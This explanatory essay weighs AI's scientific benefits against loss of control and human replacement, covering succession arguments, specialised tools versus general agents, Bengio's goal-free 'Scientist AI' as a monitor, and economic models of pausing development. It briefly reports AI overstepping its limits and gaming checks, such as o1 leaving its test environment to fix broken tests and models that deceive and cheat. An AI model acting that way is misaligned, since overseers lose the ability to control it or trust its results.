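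The economist Robin Hanson makes a related argument in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), comparing AIs to descendants who might one day live in space. He argues that before any such people exist, evolution gives us no general reason to favour one kind of descendant and be hostile to another. He allows an exception for people who expect their own descendants to be less well suited to space. With AI, that exception could cover nearly every parent, because they could expect their grandchildren to be less well suited than machines to a world that machines had built.

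Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on how machines learn from reward, thinks succession is inevitable. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it follows from four things:

1. No government or organisation controls the whole world, and people don't agree on how to run it.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
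4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

He counts AI-enhanced people among the possible successors. In his view, the universe is moving from an age of living things, which copy themselves without understanding how they work, to an age of designed things. He thinks we can choose whether to see AIs as our offspring or as strangers, and he recommends being proud of them. In *The future of AI*, a talk at an event on AI for science, Sutton (2026) likewise urged people to embrace AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

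Sutton's fourth step is open to question. In Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, objected to Sutton that people too readily equate intelligence with dominance. Many academics are cleverer than the politicians who set their universities' budgets. But the difference in intelligence between a professor and a politician is tiny compared with the difference between either of them and a chimpanzee, and chimpanzees now survive largely where people let them. If superintelligence is as far ahead of us as we are of chimpanzees, the fourth step is plausible.

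Succession wouldn't be good just because it was inevitable. Death is inevitable too, and doctors are still right to postpone it. Sutton's reason for pride also fits current AI poorly. He says we understand how designed intelligence works, but developers train today's models instead of designing them in detail. They understand only a little of what happens inside a model, much as parents understand only a little of how their child's mind works.

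The comparison with children has its own problems. Parents usually die before their children regardless of what the children do, so an ordinary new generation doesn't cut anyone's life short. Kinship with our successors also matters less than what they value. Patel pointed out that the Nazis were human too, and that people would still be right to worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis.

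In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) assumed that intelligent machines would "share our goals and values". But if they did, they would presumably think it wrong to kill people or take away their control over their own lives, and so would not replace people who wanted to stay.

### Who could agree to it?

Sutton told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". This is hard to reconcile with his argument that succession will happen because nobody can prevent it, since it would then be imposed on anyone who would stop it if they could. Sutton also observed, correctly, that most people already have little influence over nuclear weapons or governments, but this does not mean they have agreed to give up the influence they have.

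Moravec's 1993 plan was the most careful attempt to solve this problem. In it, robots do all the work on Earth, and taxes on robot companies pay everyone a pension, with a retirement age that gradually falls towards birth. Only people can vote, and they write laws into the companies' software. Anyone may become a machine but must give up their legal standing as a human being and leave Earth. The machines grow without limit in space, which keeps the most dangerous ones away from people who prefer to stay human.

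But the plan's safeguards are weaker than they look. Moravec expected companies to learn so much about human psychology that they would steer their customers "like adults redirecting toddlers". Voters who are so easily steered would not be much of a check on those companies. The machines in space would also be free to change their built-in laws, so people on Earth would depend on their restraint. Moravec uses Kuwait and Saudi Arabia as examples of how contented people can be without having to work, but Kulveit and colleagues see this kind of oil-funded state as a warning, because it needs its citizens less.

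Another defence of succession compares humanity to a tribe of hunter-gatherers facing the spread of farming. Farmers destroyed many tribes, but a much larger human world continued, and few people today would reverse the change. But the tribes were right to resist, and what farmers later achieved did not give them a right to kill anyone. People now alive could likewise accept that a machine civilisation would be magnificent and still refuse to be replaced by it.

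The idea has followers in the AI industry. *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) reports a Silicon Valley dinner at which the host told guests, who all worked in AI, that they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically. This is one guest's paraphrase, so it doesn't show how common the belief is. The guests were free to decide for themselves whether to have children biologically, but a claim about "the last generation" also applies to people who weren't at the dinner.

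### What health cannot buy

People could live longer and still lose much that makes life worthwhile. In *Curing cancer won't redeem AI*, Teslo (2026) argues that medical progress would not address people's main fear about AI, that it will make them unnecessary. Work gives people status, a sense of belonging and some control over their lives, as well as income. She cites a poll in which Americans overwhelmingly preferred well-paid jobs to direct income support as the response to AI.

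Teslo has a background in biology and considers curing disease a noble mission, but she thinks a vague promise of cures is not worth permanently diminishing most people's existence. In her view, AI companies talk about cancer because people still know how to discuss the value of health but have become much less sure how to discuss dignity and purpose.

The poll only partly supports her. It compared jobs with payments, not with cures, and some people may have preferred jobs because they don't trust a government to keep paying. Health and control over one's life are also hard to separate. Someone with advanced Alzheimer's disease has lost more of that control than someone who has lost a job. Teslo's argument is strongest where the loss is permanent and affects nearly everyone, and much weaker as a reason to withhold a treatment that would put a few thousand people out of work.

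The Catholic Church has also treated AI as a threat to more than income. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is about "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence". Leo signed it on 15 May, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, a letter on capital and labour during the Industrial Revolution. The earlier letter condemned employers who treated workers as things for making money.

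Catholic teaching holds that every person has dignity, whether or not they are useful. A person can therefore lose her job to a machine, and perhaps her sense of purpose, without losing her dignity. Employers and governments can still violate that dignity by treating her as surplus, even if they pay for her medical care.

People who aren't religious can hold a similar view. Immanuel Kant held that an equivalent can replace anything that has a price, but nothing can replace what has dignity. This is a strong argument against killing people, or taking away their say in their future, for the sake of better science. It is less help with ordinary policy, such as how to divide money between hospitals and retraining, because sick people and redundant workers have the same dignity.

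### What people say they fear and want

YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over online for Anthropic (2026) in November and December 2025. Respondents chose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. The most common choice was curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's (48%), followed by helping people with disabilities (36%). If people had chosen at random, each hope would have got about 18%.

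The survey's respondents also marked which of 20 possible harms concerned them personally and rated how worried they were. Some 64% were at least somewhat worried about job losses, 56% about people becoming unable to think for themselves and 52% about misinformation. Each of the other 17 harms worried at least a quarter of respondents but fewer than half. Fewer respondents worried about AI "going rogue" than about criminals using it.

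The 64% who feared job losses and the 48% who hoped for cures can't be compared directly, because people could name only three hopes but any number of fears, and being "somewhat worried" counted as a fear. People also didn't have to choose between the two, so their answers don't show whether they would give up their jobs for a cure.

The answers about work fit Teslo's argument better. Three-quarters of respondents thought AI was at least as good as people at research. Yet even for the tasks at which they rated AI most highly, nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own jobs. They may have feared for their pay, but they clearly didn't think a machine should do the work just because it could.

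People who depend most on AI may be the least likely to notice a problem. About a third of people who weren't worried about dependence said they would feel significant disruption if AI disappeared the next day, compared with about a fifth of those who were worried. Among people who used AI daily at work, 54% were worried about job losses, compared with 70% of people who never used it. Daily users may have learned AI's limits, or people who like AI may use it more.

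Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used, and 71% wanted the government to be involved. When asked to choose three ways to make sure AI benefits humanity, 47% included holding companies legally liable for harm, 44% putting safety before growth and 27% slowing development. Anthropic, which has its own interests in regulation, chose the questions. The survey also predates the security incidents and mathematical proofs of 2026, either of which could have changed people's minds.

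### Knowledge with nobody to know it

If machines replaced people altogether, research might go faster than ever, but most of its practical value to people would be gone, because a medicine can't cure anyone with nobody to take it. The remaining value would be in knowing things, which seems to require somebody who knows them.

The philosopher G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if nobody ever saw either. By 1912 he had come to think that nothing could be good in itself without some consciousness. His later view is more convincing when applied to knowledge. Suppose a computer keeps proving theorems for a million years after the last person dies, and nothing, including the computer, is aware of them. It is hard to see what value the last thousand years of theorems would add. If the computer were conscious and curious, its discoveries could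 matter a great deal. So anyone who defends machine succession on the grounds of the science it would produce also has to argue that the machines would be conscious.

People might instead survive but no longer understand what machines discover. In *After Life*, Moravec (1989) looked forward to "a few eons" of exploring the universe, but thought a long life would lose much of its point if machines had to explain their discoveries to him in "baby-talk". He hoped to avoid this by becoming a machine himself.

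He probably exaggerated how much most people would mind. Few of us understand how our phones work, and we don't find life pointless because of it. But somebody does understand them, and anyone curious can try to learn. If machines purify a town's water by a method no human can follow, the residents still have clean water, but they can't tell whether to object when the machines change the method.

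## Whether science can have the gains without machines that could replace people

People would not have to weigh the benefit of new cures against the risk of being replaced if one kind of AI produced the cures and a different kind posed the danger. Javorsky proposes using specialised tools to find cures. The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes putting the heaviest restrictions on systems that combine autonomy, generality and high intelligence. Yoshua Bengio proposes building an AI that explains and predicts but has no goals. Critics reply that the qualities that make an AI useful to science also make it dangerous.

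### Javorsky's case for tools

Javorsky thinks the companies racing to build superintelligence are taking credit for what other people's models have achieved. She told the Center for Humane Technology in April 2026 that progress in medicine comes from scientists who build a model for one problem and train it on carefully prepared data. Many of these scientists work at universities or small start-ups.

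One of her examples is predicting whether a drug will be toxic. Researchers have large libraries of compounds with known effects on people, so a model can learn which features tend to go with harm. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 candidate drugs, of which 100 are toxic. A model that catches 80% of the toxic ones and wrongly rejects 10% of the others would leave 830 candidates, only 20 of them toxic. Chemists would still decide which to make, and doctors would still test them, but they would waste less time on drugs that would fail. Similar models help surgeons judge from images whether they have removed a whole tumour.

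Such a model could not replace humanity, and loss of control is hardly a concern. It produces a number, can't act on it, and has learned nothing about computers, money or people.

Javorsky would also spend more on measurement. UK Biobank has followed 500,000 people for about 20 years, and researchers can use fairly ordinary machine learning to look for early signs of Alzheimer's disease in its data. She would also like AI to reduce the cost of making CAR T therapy, which treats cancer with a patient's own modified immune cells and can cost more than $400,000. Some problems don't need better AI. Companies have abandoned promising antibiotics, including some found with AI, because doctors keep new antibiotics in reserve, so sales would not cover the cost of approval.

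In *F Cancer*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agrees with much of Javorsky's essay, most of all with its objection to treating technology as a cure-all. But good data aren't always enough without a better algorithm. Biologists had been adding protein structures to the Protein Data Bank since 1971, but structure predictions became reliably accurate only in 2020, when DeepMind designed a better model, AlphaFold. AlphaFold is a specialised tool, so this example is not an argument against such tools.

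Javorsky goes too far when she says that her approach avoids the systemic risks and lets you "have your cake and eat it too". A model that predicts how viruses mutate could help someone make a worse virus, and specialised tools can take people's jobs. Her argument is also mainly about medicine, and she accepts that AI could greatly speed up mathematics and physics, where researchers already know the basic rules.

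### Aguirre's dangerous combination

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, allows much more than Javorsky's tools. (He helped to found the Future of Life Institute, where she works, so their agreement is not independent evidence.) He sorts AI systems by three properties:

- **Autonomy:** the system can carry out many steps or take complex actions without much human oversight.
- **Generality:** it can do a wide range of tasks, including ones its developers didn't train it for.
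- **Intelligence:** it matches human experts at the tasks it does best and, if it is a general system, across a broad range of them.

A self-driving car is autonomous and AlphaFold is highly intelligent, but both are narrow. People are autonomous, intelligent and general, and Aguirre argues that a machine with all three properties could replace them wholesale.

Under his proposal, developers could train a system that is strong in one property without asking anyone. They would have to register a system that is strong in two. They would need government approval before training a system that is strong in all three, and before releasing it they would have to show that the risk of major harm was below a set level and that nobody could remove its off switch. Only systems above a limit on computing power would be prohibited outright, until countries agreed to raise the limit. AlphaFold would be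 far below the limit, as it took about a hundred-thousandth of the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-4.

A laboratory could have superhuman specialised models, robots that each do one kind of work, and general assistants that leave important decisions to people. Aguirre writes that to improve nuclear physics, "we don't need AI to be a nuclear physicist", because we already have nuclear physicists. He admits that cures would take longer this way and calls this "a real cost".

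Aguirre's rule is meant to prevent loss of control and succession, but he also expects it to protect wages. He cites modelling like that of Kulveit and colleagues, in which wages rise and then collapse, and wants to stop before the collapse. But his rule limits what a single system can do, not how much of the economy is automated. An employer could combine twenty narrow tools and leave people with very little to do. Aguirre himself thinks "huge labor displacement is still probable".

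### A scientist without goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an AI needs three things to escape human control: intelligence, the ability to act, and goals. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would be highly intelligent but have no goals, and it could act only by giving probabilities. Its world model would generate theories that could explain the data, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit well. Its inference machine would answer questions by averaging over all the plausible theories instead of relying on one.

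Suppose a drug has stopped working on a tumour. The cancer cells may be pumping it out, or its target molecule may have mutated, and the data fit both theories equally well. The system would look for the experiment most likely to show which is right. One option is to block the pumps, which has a 90% chance of making the drug work again if the pumps are to blame, but only a 10% chance if the target has mutated. Either result would raise the probability of one theory from 50% to 90%, which by the standard measure of information removes 53% of the uncertainty. A test expected to give the same result under both theories would remove none. People would run the chosen experiment and add the result to the data, and the cycle would start again.

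A system with no goals has no reason to resist retraining, so this design addresses the cause of loss of control. Bengio and colleagues still see ways the risk could return. A published forecast can change what happens, as when a prediction that a candidate will lose discourages her supporters from voting. If two different forecasts would each come true once people read them, a forecaster could choose the outcome by choosing which one to publish. They propose asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

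They also want the system to separate what is true from what people write. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. The Scientist AI would treat this as evidence that the company made the statement and estimate separately whether the product is safe. That would be valuable in medicine, where the best-funded descriptions of a drug often come from its maker.

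A Scientist AI could also supervise agents. If an agent proposed installing a software update, for example, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and people could block the update if it was too high. The Scientist AI would average over theories, so if two readings of the evidence were equally plausible, and one implied a 40% chance of serious harm and the other none, it would estimate 20%. A system that settled on one reading might report no danger. Bengio and colleagues add that the supervisor must be at least as capable as the agent, so this plan works only if goal-free systems keep up with agents.

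It is unknown whether designs like the Scientist AI, proposed by Bengio and colleagues, can give science these gains without the risk of replacing people. Unlike AlphaFold, which has a record of results, the Scientist AI so far has mainly arguments in its favour. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that such designs depart considerably from the way developers train leading models. At the time of the proposal, researchers had tried its core methods only on fairly short theories in particular fields. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) develops the mathematical case for safety but still discusses what a concrete design would require.

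A machine that formed the theories and chose the experiments would do little to protect scientists' jobs, even if it worked. It would take over what many scientists consider the best part of their work and leave people the manual tasks in the lab.

### Would tools stay tools?

The philanthropist Holden Karnofsky proposed in 2011 that advanced AI could work as a tool, like Google Maps. A tool works out the best action and shows it to the user, whereas an agent carries the action out itself. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern replies that people would rather be driven than given directions, so companies that use agents will beat companies that use tools, particularly as the machines get faster and the people checking them don't. For example, if a trading program spends half its time waiting for a person, speeding up the computer can at most double the program's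 overall speed.

This argument is powerful in finance but much less so in a biology laboratory. If an experiment on cells takes a week, waiting an hour for a scientist's approval adds only 0.6%. If a program can test an idea in a minute, the same hour makes each attempt 61 times as long. Keeping people in charge therefore costs least in the slow experiments that cures depend on, and most in mathematics and software. (It would cost more in biology too if robots ran thousands of experiments at once, since a scientist who spends an hour on each can approve only about 40 a week.)

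Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and what to try next. A clinical trial that adapts to early results, for example, can sometimes finish with far fewer patients than usual. Because an agent can always decline to act, its best performance should be at least as good as a tool's.

But an AI agent's worst performance can be much worse than a tool AI's, which is what people fear. A system can also make many of the choices Gwern lists inside a computer, without access to the internet or a bank account. The Scientist AI would choose experiments without carrying them out, and statisticians were running adaptive trials long before AI agents existed.

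Gwern's warning about supervision is harder to answer. People check a tool less carefully as it becomes more reliable. A chemist who has approved 500 good suggestions will probably not read the next one very closely. By then the tool is effectively an agent, even though nobody decided to make it one.

A tool that makes plans could also recommend that its owner give it more control. *Tools want to become agents* points out that such a tool is one of its owner's most useful resources, so the best plan may be to let it do more. Someone who asked for the fastest way to find a malaria drug might be told to give the AI control of the laboratory. That could be excellent advice, and the tool could give it without wanting power. A model that only predicts toxicity could not make such a recommendation.

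According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, developers can't keep an AI docile just by wanting it to be, because training it on harder problems makes it more persistent. During one evaluation, OpenAI's o1 model got out of its test environment to fix broken tests. This is evidence against relying on general models to stay passive, but not against using AlphaFold.

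Barnett made the most direct case against separating the benefits from the risk in the 2026 forum discussion of his post. Someone had suggested speeding up tools like AlphaFold while slowing down language models. Barnett replied that general agents would do far more for health, because medicine depends on whole industries and not only on discoveries. He argued that more money for medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because the scanners also required things like large plants for liquefying helium. He believed that general agents are risky for the same reason they are useful, so removing the danger would also remove some of the benefit.

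He is right that a protein model can't build a factory. But people built the helium plants and the scanners without AI agents, so his example suggests that agents would speed up medical progress, not that they are necessary for it. An agent's danger also doesn't have to rise as fast as its usefulness. An agent that runs a helium plant needs control of the plant's valves, but not the ability to write to strangers or copy itself to another computer.

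### Eight results and the systems behind them

So far, different kinds of AI have been responsible for different kinds of scientific result.

| Result | System | What people did | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 200 million predicted protein structures (AlphaFold) | Specialised | Chose the questions and interpreted the answers | Researchers use them |
| Fewer breast cancers missed at screening (MASAI) | Specialised | Read the images and made the diagnoses | Tested in a large trial |
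| Rentosertib, a drug for scarred lungs | Specialised | Chose the drug and tested it | Phase 3 trial |
| Better catalysts for making hydrogen (Liverpool's robot chemist) | Specialised | Set the task, then left the robot to choose experiments for days | Confirmed by experiment |
| A treatment for one dog's tumour | General | Made the decisions, with advice from ChatGPT | One animal, no trial |
| The theorem about packing trees into a network | General | Built a proof after the model suggested an approach | Proved |
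| The spanning tree algorithm | General | Checked and simplified the model's ideas | Proved |
| Anthropic's faster method for 3-SAT | General | Nothing, in finding the core algorithm | Proved |

Specialised systems produced all the results that are close to helping human patients, and people made the important decisions. If governments had restricted general agents in 2020, patients would have lost none of these results, but mathematics would have lost much more. The packing theorem needed only a suggestion, which a passive assistant could have made, but general models produced most of the reasoning for the spanning tree and 3-SAT results. The table therefore supports Javorsky on medicine and Barnett on mathematics. The Liverpool robot also shows that autonomy can be fairly safe in a system that can only do chemistry.

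However, eight examples chosen to cover different kinds of system can't show how common each kind is. The kind of system also varies with the field. All the proofs came from general models and nearly all the biology came from specialised ones, so the difference may be due to how easily people can check the results. In mathematics, general models have overtaken specialised ones. DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which did only mathematics, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, and general language models reached gold the next year. General models could also overtake specialised ones in biology.

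The slow pace of drug development also favours older tools. Insilico picked rentosertib as its candidate in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so general agents could not have competed. A drug designed by a general agent in 2026 might not reach patients until the late 2030s.

The table also leaves out indirect help. Pierson's students let a general model write the code that analyses their medical data, but any discovery would be listed as the students' own. If the table included every contributor, general models would probably appear in many more rows. A fairer comparison would give some laboratories in one field only specialised tools and passive assistants, give similar laboratories agents as well, and count the confirmed results a few years later.

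There is currently good evidence that medicine can make real progress without autonomous general AI, but not that it would progress as fast. The loss of speed would be smallest for drugs held up by trials and largest for work that consists mainly of reasoning and programming.

### Specialised tools and jobs

The MASAI trial shows how a narrow tool can both help patients and reduce the need for workers. Swedish hospitals normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. In the trial, only one radiologist read the mammograms that software rated low-risk. Kristina Lång and colleagues reported in 2023 that this cut the reading workload by 44%. If radiologists only read mammograms, hospitals would have to screen nearly 80% more women to keep them all employed.

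Radiologists have plenty of work besides reading mammograms, and many countries don't have enough radiologists. They are also better placed than workers competing with a general model, because software that reads mammograms can't replace them in a different job. Workers displaced by specialised tools can therefore recover more easily, as long as the tools don't arrive in every occupation at once.

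### A line that someone can enforce

A law that allowed predictors but banned agents would have an obvious loophole. As Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, someone could repeatedly ask a Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve a goal and have another program act on the answers. That program could be quite short. A company that runs the model on its own computers could look for this pattern of use, but a chemist asking 500 honest questions in a row might produce much the same pattern. Once people can download the model, nobody can monitor how they use it.

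Aguirre tries to close the loophole by counting a system as autonomous if people can easily make it autonomous. But this makes his rule much broader. By his definitions, the general models behind the proofs of autumn 2026 are almost certainly strong in all three properties, so their developers would have needed approval before training them. He concedes in a footnote that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that people can't easily turn into an agent. If so, the "smart and general passive" systems that he expects to deliver much of the benefit may hardly exist.

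Timing is also a problem. *LLMs as a planning overhang* warns that if governments restrict agents while promoting better tools, those tools will make any agents built later more powerful. It even considers speeding up the development of agents so that they arrive while the tools are still weak. That would be a strange policy now that capable agents exist, but the warning still applies to any tool that is good at planning.

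It may be easier to regulate systems by what they can reach than by whether they count as agents. An inspector can check whether a drug discovery system has internet access, whether it can order chemicals, and whether a person has to approve each order. The Liverpool robot would pass these checks easily. The checks would have to catch mistakes as well as cheating, since a configuration error let the Claude models reach outside systems in 2026.

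## What slower development costs and what it buys

Besides restricting what AI systems can reach, people could develop them more slowly. That could lead to more deaths, because any treatment that depends on better AI would arrive later. Each year, 62 million people die, or 0.76% of the world's population.

If AI could prevent all these deaths, a year's delay would have to cut the risk of human extinction by 0.76 percentage points to save as many living people as would die because of the delay. If AI could prevent only a tenth of the deaths, a cut of 0.08 points would be enough.

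Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease a few years before a cure arrived. He still thinks AI could soon bring many more cures, but he wants companies to slow down.

The calculation counts deaths, not years of life. If a treatment gives the people it saves another ten years on average, while extinction would take 40 years from each person alive, the delay breaks even at 0.19 points. If AI could also stop ageing, people would lose centuries in either case, and the figure would return to about 0.76. Counting all future people as well would push it close to zero.

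The calculation also leaves out every effect other than death. A delay might prevent a permanent loss of influence or let workers retrain before their jobs disappear, but it might also mean another year of blindness, pain or poverty that AI might have relieved.

Even so, 0.76 percentage points is small compared with most estimates of the danger. For someone who puts the risk at 5%, as the typical AI researcher did in 2023, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it removed about 15% of that risk. But waiting doesn't reduce the risk by itself, and it can increase it.

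### Why going slower can add risk

The economist Li Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that slower development increases state risk, which builds up over time, but not step risk, which comes with each advance. People spend longer at each level of development but still have to take the same steps.

Suppose developers will make ten more advances, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe, and that each year that passes adds a 0.5% chance. At one advance a year, the overall risk is about 14%. At one every two years, it is about 18%. In this example, a slowdown lowers the risk only if people use the extra time to make the systems or the advances safer.

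Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that if a risky technology already exists, economic growth can reduce the total risk in two ways. It brings protective technology sooner, and it makes people richer, so they are willing to pay more for safety. Economists call the second pattern a Kuznets curve. Pollution, for example, often rises as a country industrialises, then falls once people can afford to clean it up. Economists weighing growth against catastrophe have often assumed that standing still is perfectly safe, but without that assumption, the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may be high. Below that rate, faster growth lowers the total risk as well as making people richer.

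Stagnation isn't safe, because the world already has risky technologies such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. But the case for faster development also depends on conditions that are less certain to hold for AI. Someone has to spend the new wealth on safety, which a company in a race may not do, and protective technology has to arrive before the dangerous kind.

The case for moving quickly also assumes that haste doesn't make each step much more dangerous. Gan, who credits this point to Trammell and Aschenbrenner, warns that rushing to catch up after a pause could add risk if step risk rises more than in proportion to speed. Suppose that in the example above, doubling the speed also doubled the danger of each step. The safest pace would then be about 0.7 advances a year, which is slower than one a year but well above zero.

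Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result is a good argument against treating a halt to all technological progress as the safe choice, but it gives little support for speeding up general-purpose AI in particular, since a society could get growth and protective technology from other sources.

### What people could learn by waiting

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), model a technology that might do serious harm. Society gradually learns whether it does, but businesses that have adopted it may be unable to stop using it. The best policy in their model is to adopt it slowly at first, then faster as evidence of safety accumulates. A more productive technology can justify slower adoption if the damage it might do grows with its productivity. Companies adopt too quickly when other people bear part of the harm.

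An example shows why waiting can be valuable. Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of being safe, in which case it yields benefits worth 10 a year for ten years. Otherwise it does no good and causes irreversible harm of 100. Adopting it now is worth 80 − 20, or 60, on average. Waiting a year reduces the expected benefit to 72 but gives researchers a chance to discover any danger in time. The wait is worthwhile if that chance is above 40%.

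Some dangers appear only with time, and others only when people use a technology on a larger scale. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both. In the model, a company decides how far to expand a technology, and nobody can undo the expansion. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, which can't tell what else the company has learned. The company is also more eager to expand than society is, because it keeps more of the gains or suffers less of the harm.

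Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator works out how far it would expand the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information, and sets that as the limit. The limit changes as evidence comes in. If the company expands as far as the limit allows, society gets what the regulator would have chosen. If the company goes more slowly, it must have learned something discouraging or expect to learn something useful soon. Because the company is keener to expand than society is, any reason that persuades it to hold back also justifies holding back for society.

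Under this rule, society does at least as well, on average, as it would if the regulator were in charge, whatever the company knows. No rule can guarantee more, because the company might know nothing the regulator doesn't. When the technology has a limited number of levels, this is also the only rule that both provides that guarantee and would never give the regulator good reason to replace it later.

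This is a strong case for a limit that changes with the evidence rather than a fixed one, but it doesn't establish how high the limit should be. The argument also fails if a company holds back for a bad reason, such as protecting sales of an older product. And the model has only one company, so no competitor can overtake it while it waits.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that studying their dangers was like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can study the behaviour that worries them. He believes an extra year or two would now greatly reduce the risk. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, adds that restraint is only one of three things that make development safer, along with progress on safety and the ability to judge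 how much risk the next advance involves.

### From 75% to 8%

Gan's paper contains the most detailed estimate of what a year could achieve. In his model, a company divides its computing power among serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer. The danger per month is

[h(F) + k(F) × v] × e^(−S)

where F is the capability of the best model, v is how fast capability is rising, h is the state risk, k is the step risk and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each addition of about 0.69 to S halves both kinds of danger, for the current model and all later ones.

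The main inputs come from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In the example, companies working at full speed take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates programming to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental tasks. At that speed, the chance that people irreversibly lose control along the way is 75%.

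Gan adds his own assumptions that computing power doubles every six months and that, at full speed, the company devotes half of it to making models more capable, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. He also assumes that state risk and step risk contribute equally to the total danger, and that three-quarters of that danger comes in the last three months.

The regulator wants to promise that the danger will never exceed about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, and that no advance will come more than a year late, because a foreign rival might catch up. In Gan's main policy, the company spends the first 12 months using all its computing power for safety research, while its capability does not advance. It then follows its original development path a year behind schedule.

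Growing computing power makes this feasible. After a year the company has four times as much, so it can repeat the original capability research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and the other seven-eighths can go to safety. By the end, the chance of catastrophe is 8%.

Customers get no services for 30 months. They lose everything they would have had in the first two years but only 13% of the value they would have had over five years, because most of that value comes later, when the models are better and computing is more plentiful. These customers would include scientists, so research would suffer too, though laboratories could still run specialised models on their own computers.

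If safety research is as productive as Gan's central case assumes, the company can reach the same 8% remaining risk with a smaller loss to customers. It spends 7.5 months on safety alone and then keeps 39% of its computing power for customers, who lose 4.1% of the five-year value.

### The number nobody has measured

In Gan's central case, a month of safety research at the usual 5% share removes 8.3% of all later danger. Nobody has measured this figure. Gan chose it to match another of the AI Futures Project's judgments, that a well-run cap on risk could reduce the 75% to about 40%. He treated the cap as a 12-month pause and calculated how productive safety research would have to be to achieve that reduction. The fall from 75% to 8% therefore follows from a set of guesses and is not a forecast.

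The main policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as in the central case. Below 57%, no policy can keep both. The final model would be more than fifty times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger 5.8 times. Even if safety research got all the computing power, each halving would take 2.9 months in the central case, so all of them would take about 17 months. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the year's delay. If research were less than 57% as productive, the halvings alone would take more than 30 months.

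If safety research achieved nothing, most ways of slowing down would do harm. Limiting capability research to 7.7% of computing power would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Allowing AI researchers to use only older models would raise it by 16.8 points, because it would prolong the last and most dangerous stage. An early pause would still lower the risk by 4.7 points, because the company would have more computing power afterwards and spend less time with dangerous models. But that benefit relies on the questionable assumption that faster development does not make each step more dangerous.

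Gan also assumes that what researchers learn from weak models still works on strong ones. If half of that knowledge became useless along the way, and stronger models made research up to three times as productive, the best time for a 12-month pause would be about nine months in. A pause then would leave a 27% risk, compared with 30% for a pause at the start.

The case for delay also holds when the starting risk is far below 75%. If the risk is 5% and the rest of Gan's model is unchanged, a year's pause would save as many lives as were lost by waiting even if safety research were only about a fifth as productive as he assumes and AI could otherwise prevent every death. Someone who opposes a year's delay on behalf of patients has to believe that the risk is very small, that the delay would achieve almost nothing, or that a rival would use it to get ahead.

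### What rivals change

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each company divides its resources between speed and safety. When more companies share the same total resources, they devote more of those resources to speed, and the resulting AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

When there are more than a critical number of companies, they race to build AGI even though each expects to be worse off for having built it. They race because a company that holds back may still suffer a catastrophe caused by a rival. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public competitor can help in some circumstances. But mergers would leave fewer people in charge of the technology, making an extreme concentration of power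 more likely.

Rivals abroad are harder to restrain. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying them. A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), models a follower that starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. The follower has less to copy as it closes the gap, so catching up takes 12 months. Gan fitted the model to match the AI Futures Project's estimate, so this result does not confirm it.

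He also finds that a rule can make one country's companies safer but the world less safe. A monthly ceiling on risk and a ban on using the newest models for research slow the leading country mainly near the end. The country behind it can then catch up by building very capable but less safe systems. Rules that reserve fixed shares of computing power for customers and safety spread the delay more evenly.

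If both countries pause, their computing power still grows, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a secret programme could reach the frontier. In Gan's example, both sides have enough reason to cooperate for about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways to "pace" AI development. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) explains that the word appeals because it means choosing how fast to go and adjusting the speed as conditions change, whereas a pause stops progress. He also complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice.

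The AI Futures Project had offered four options in August:

1. A temporary pause, with all computing power going to customers.
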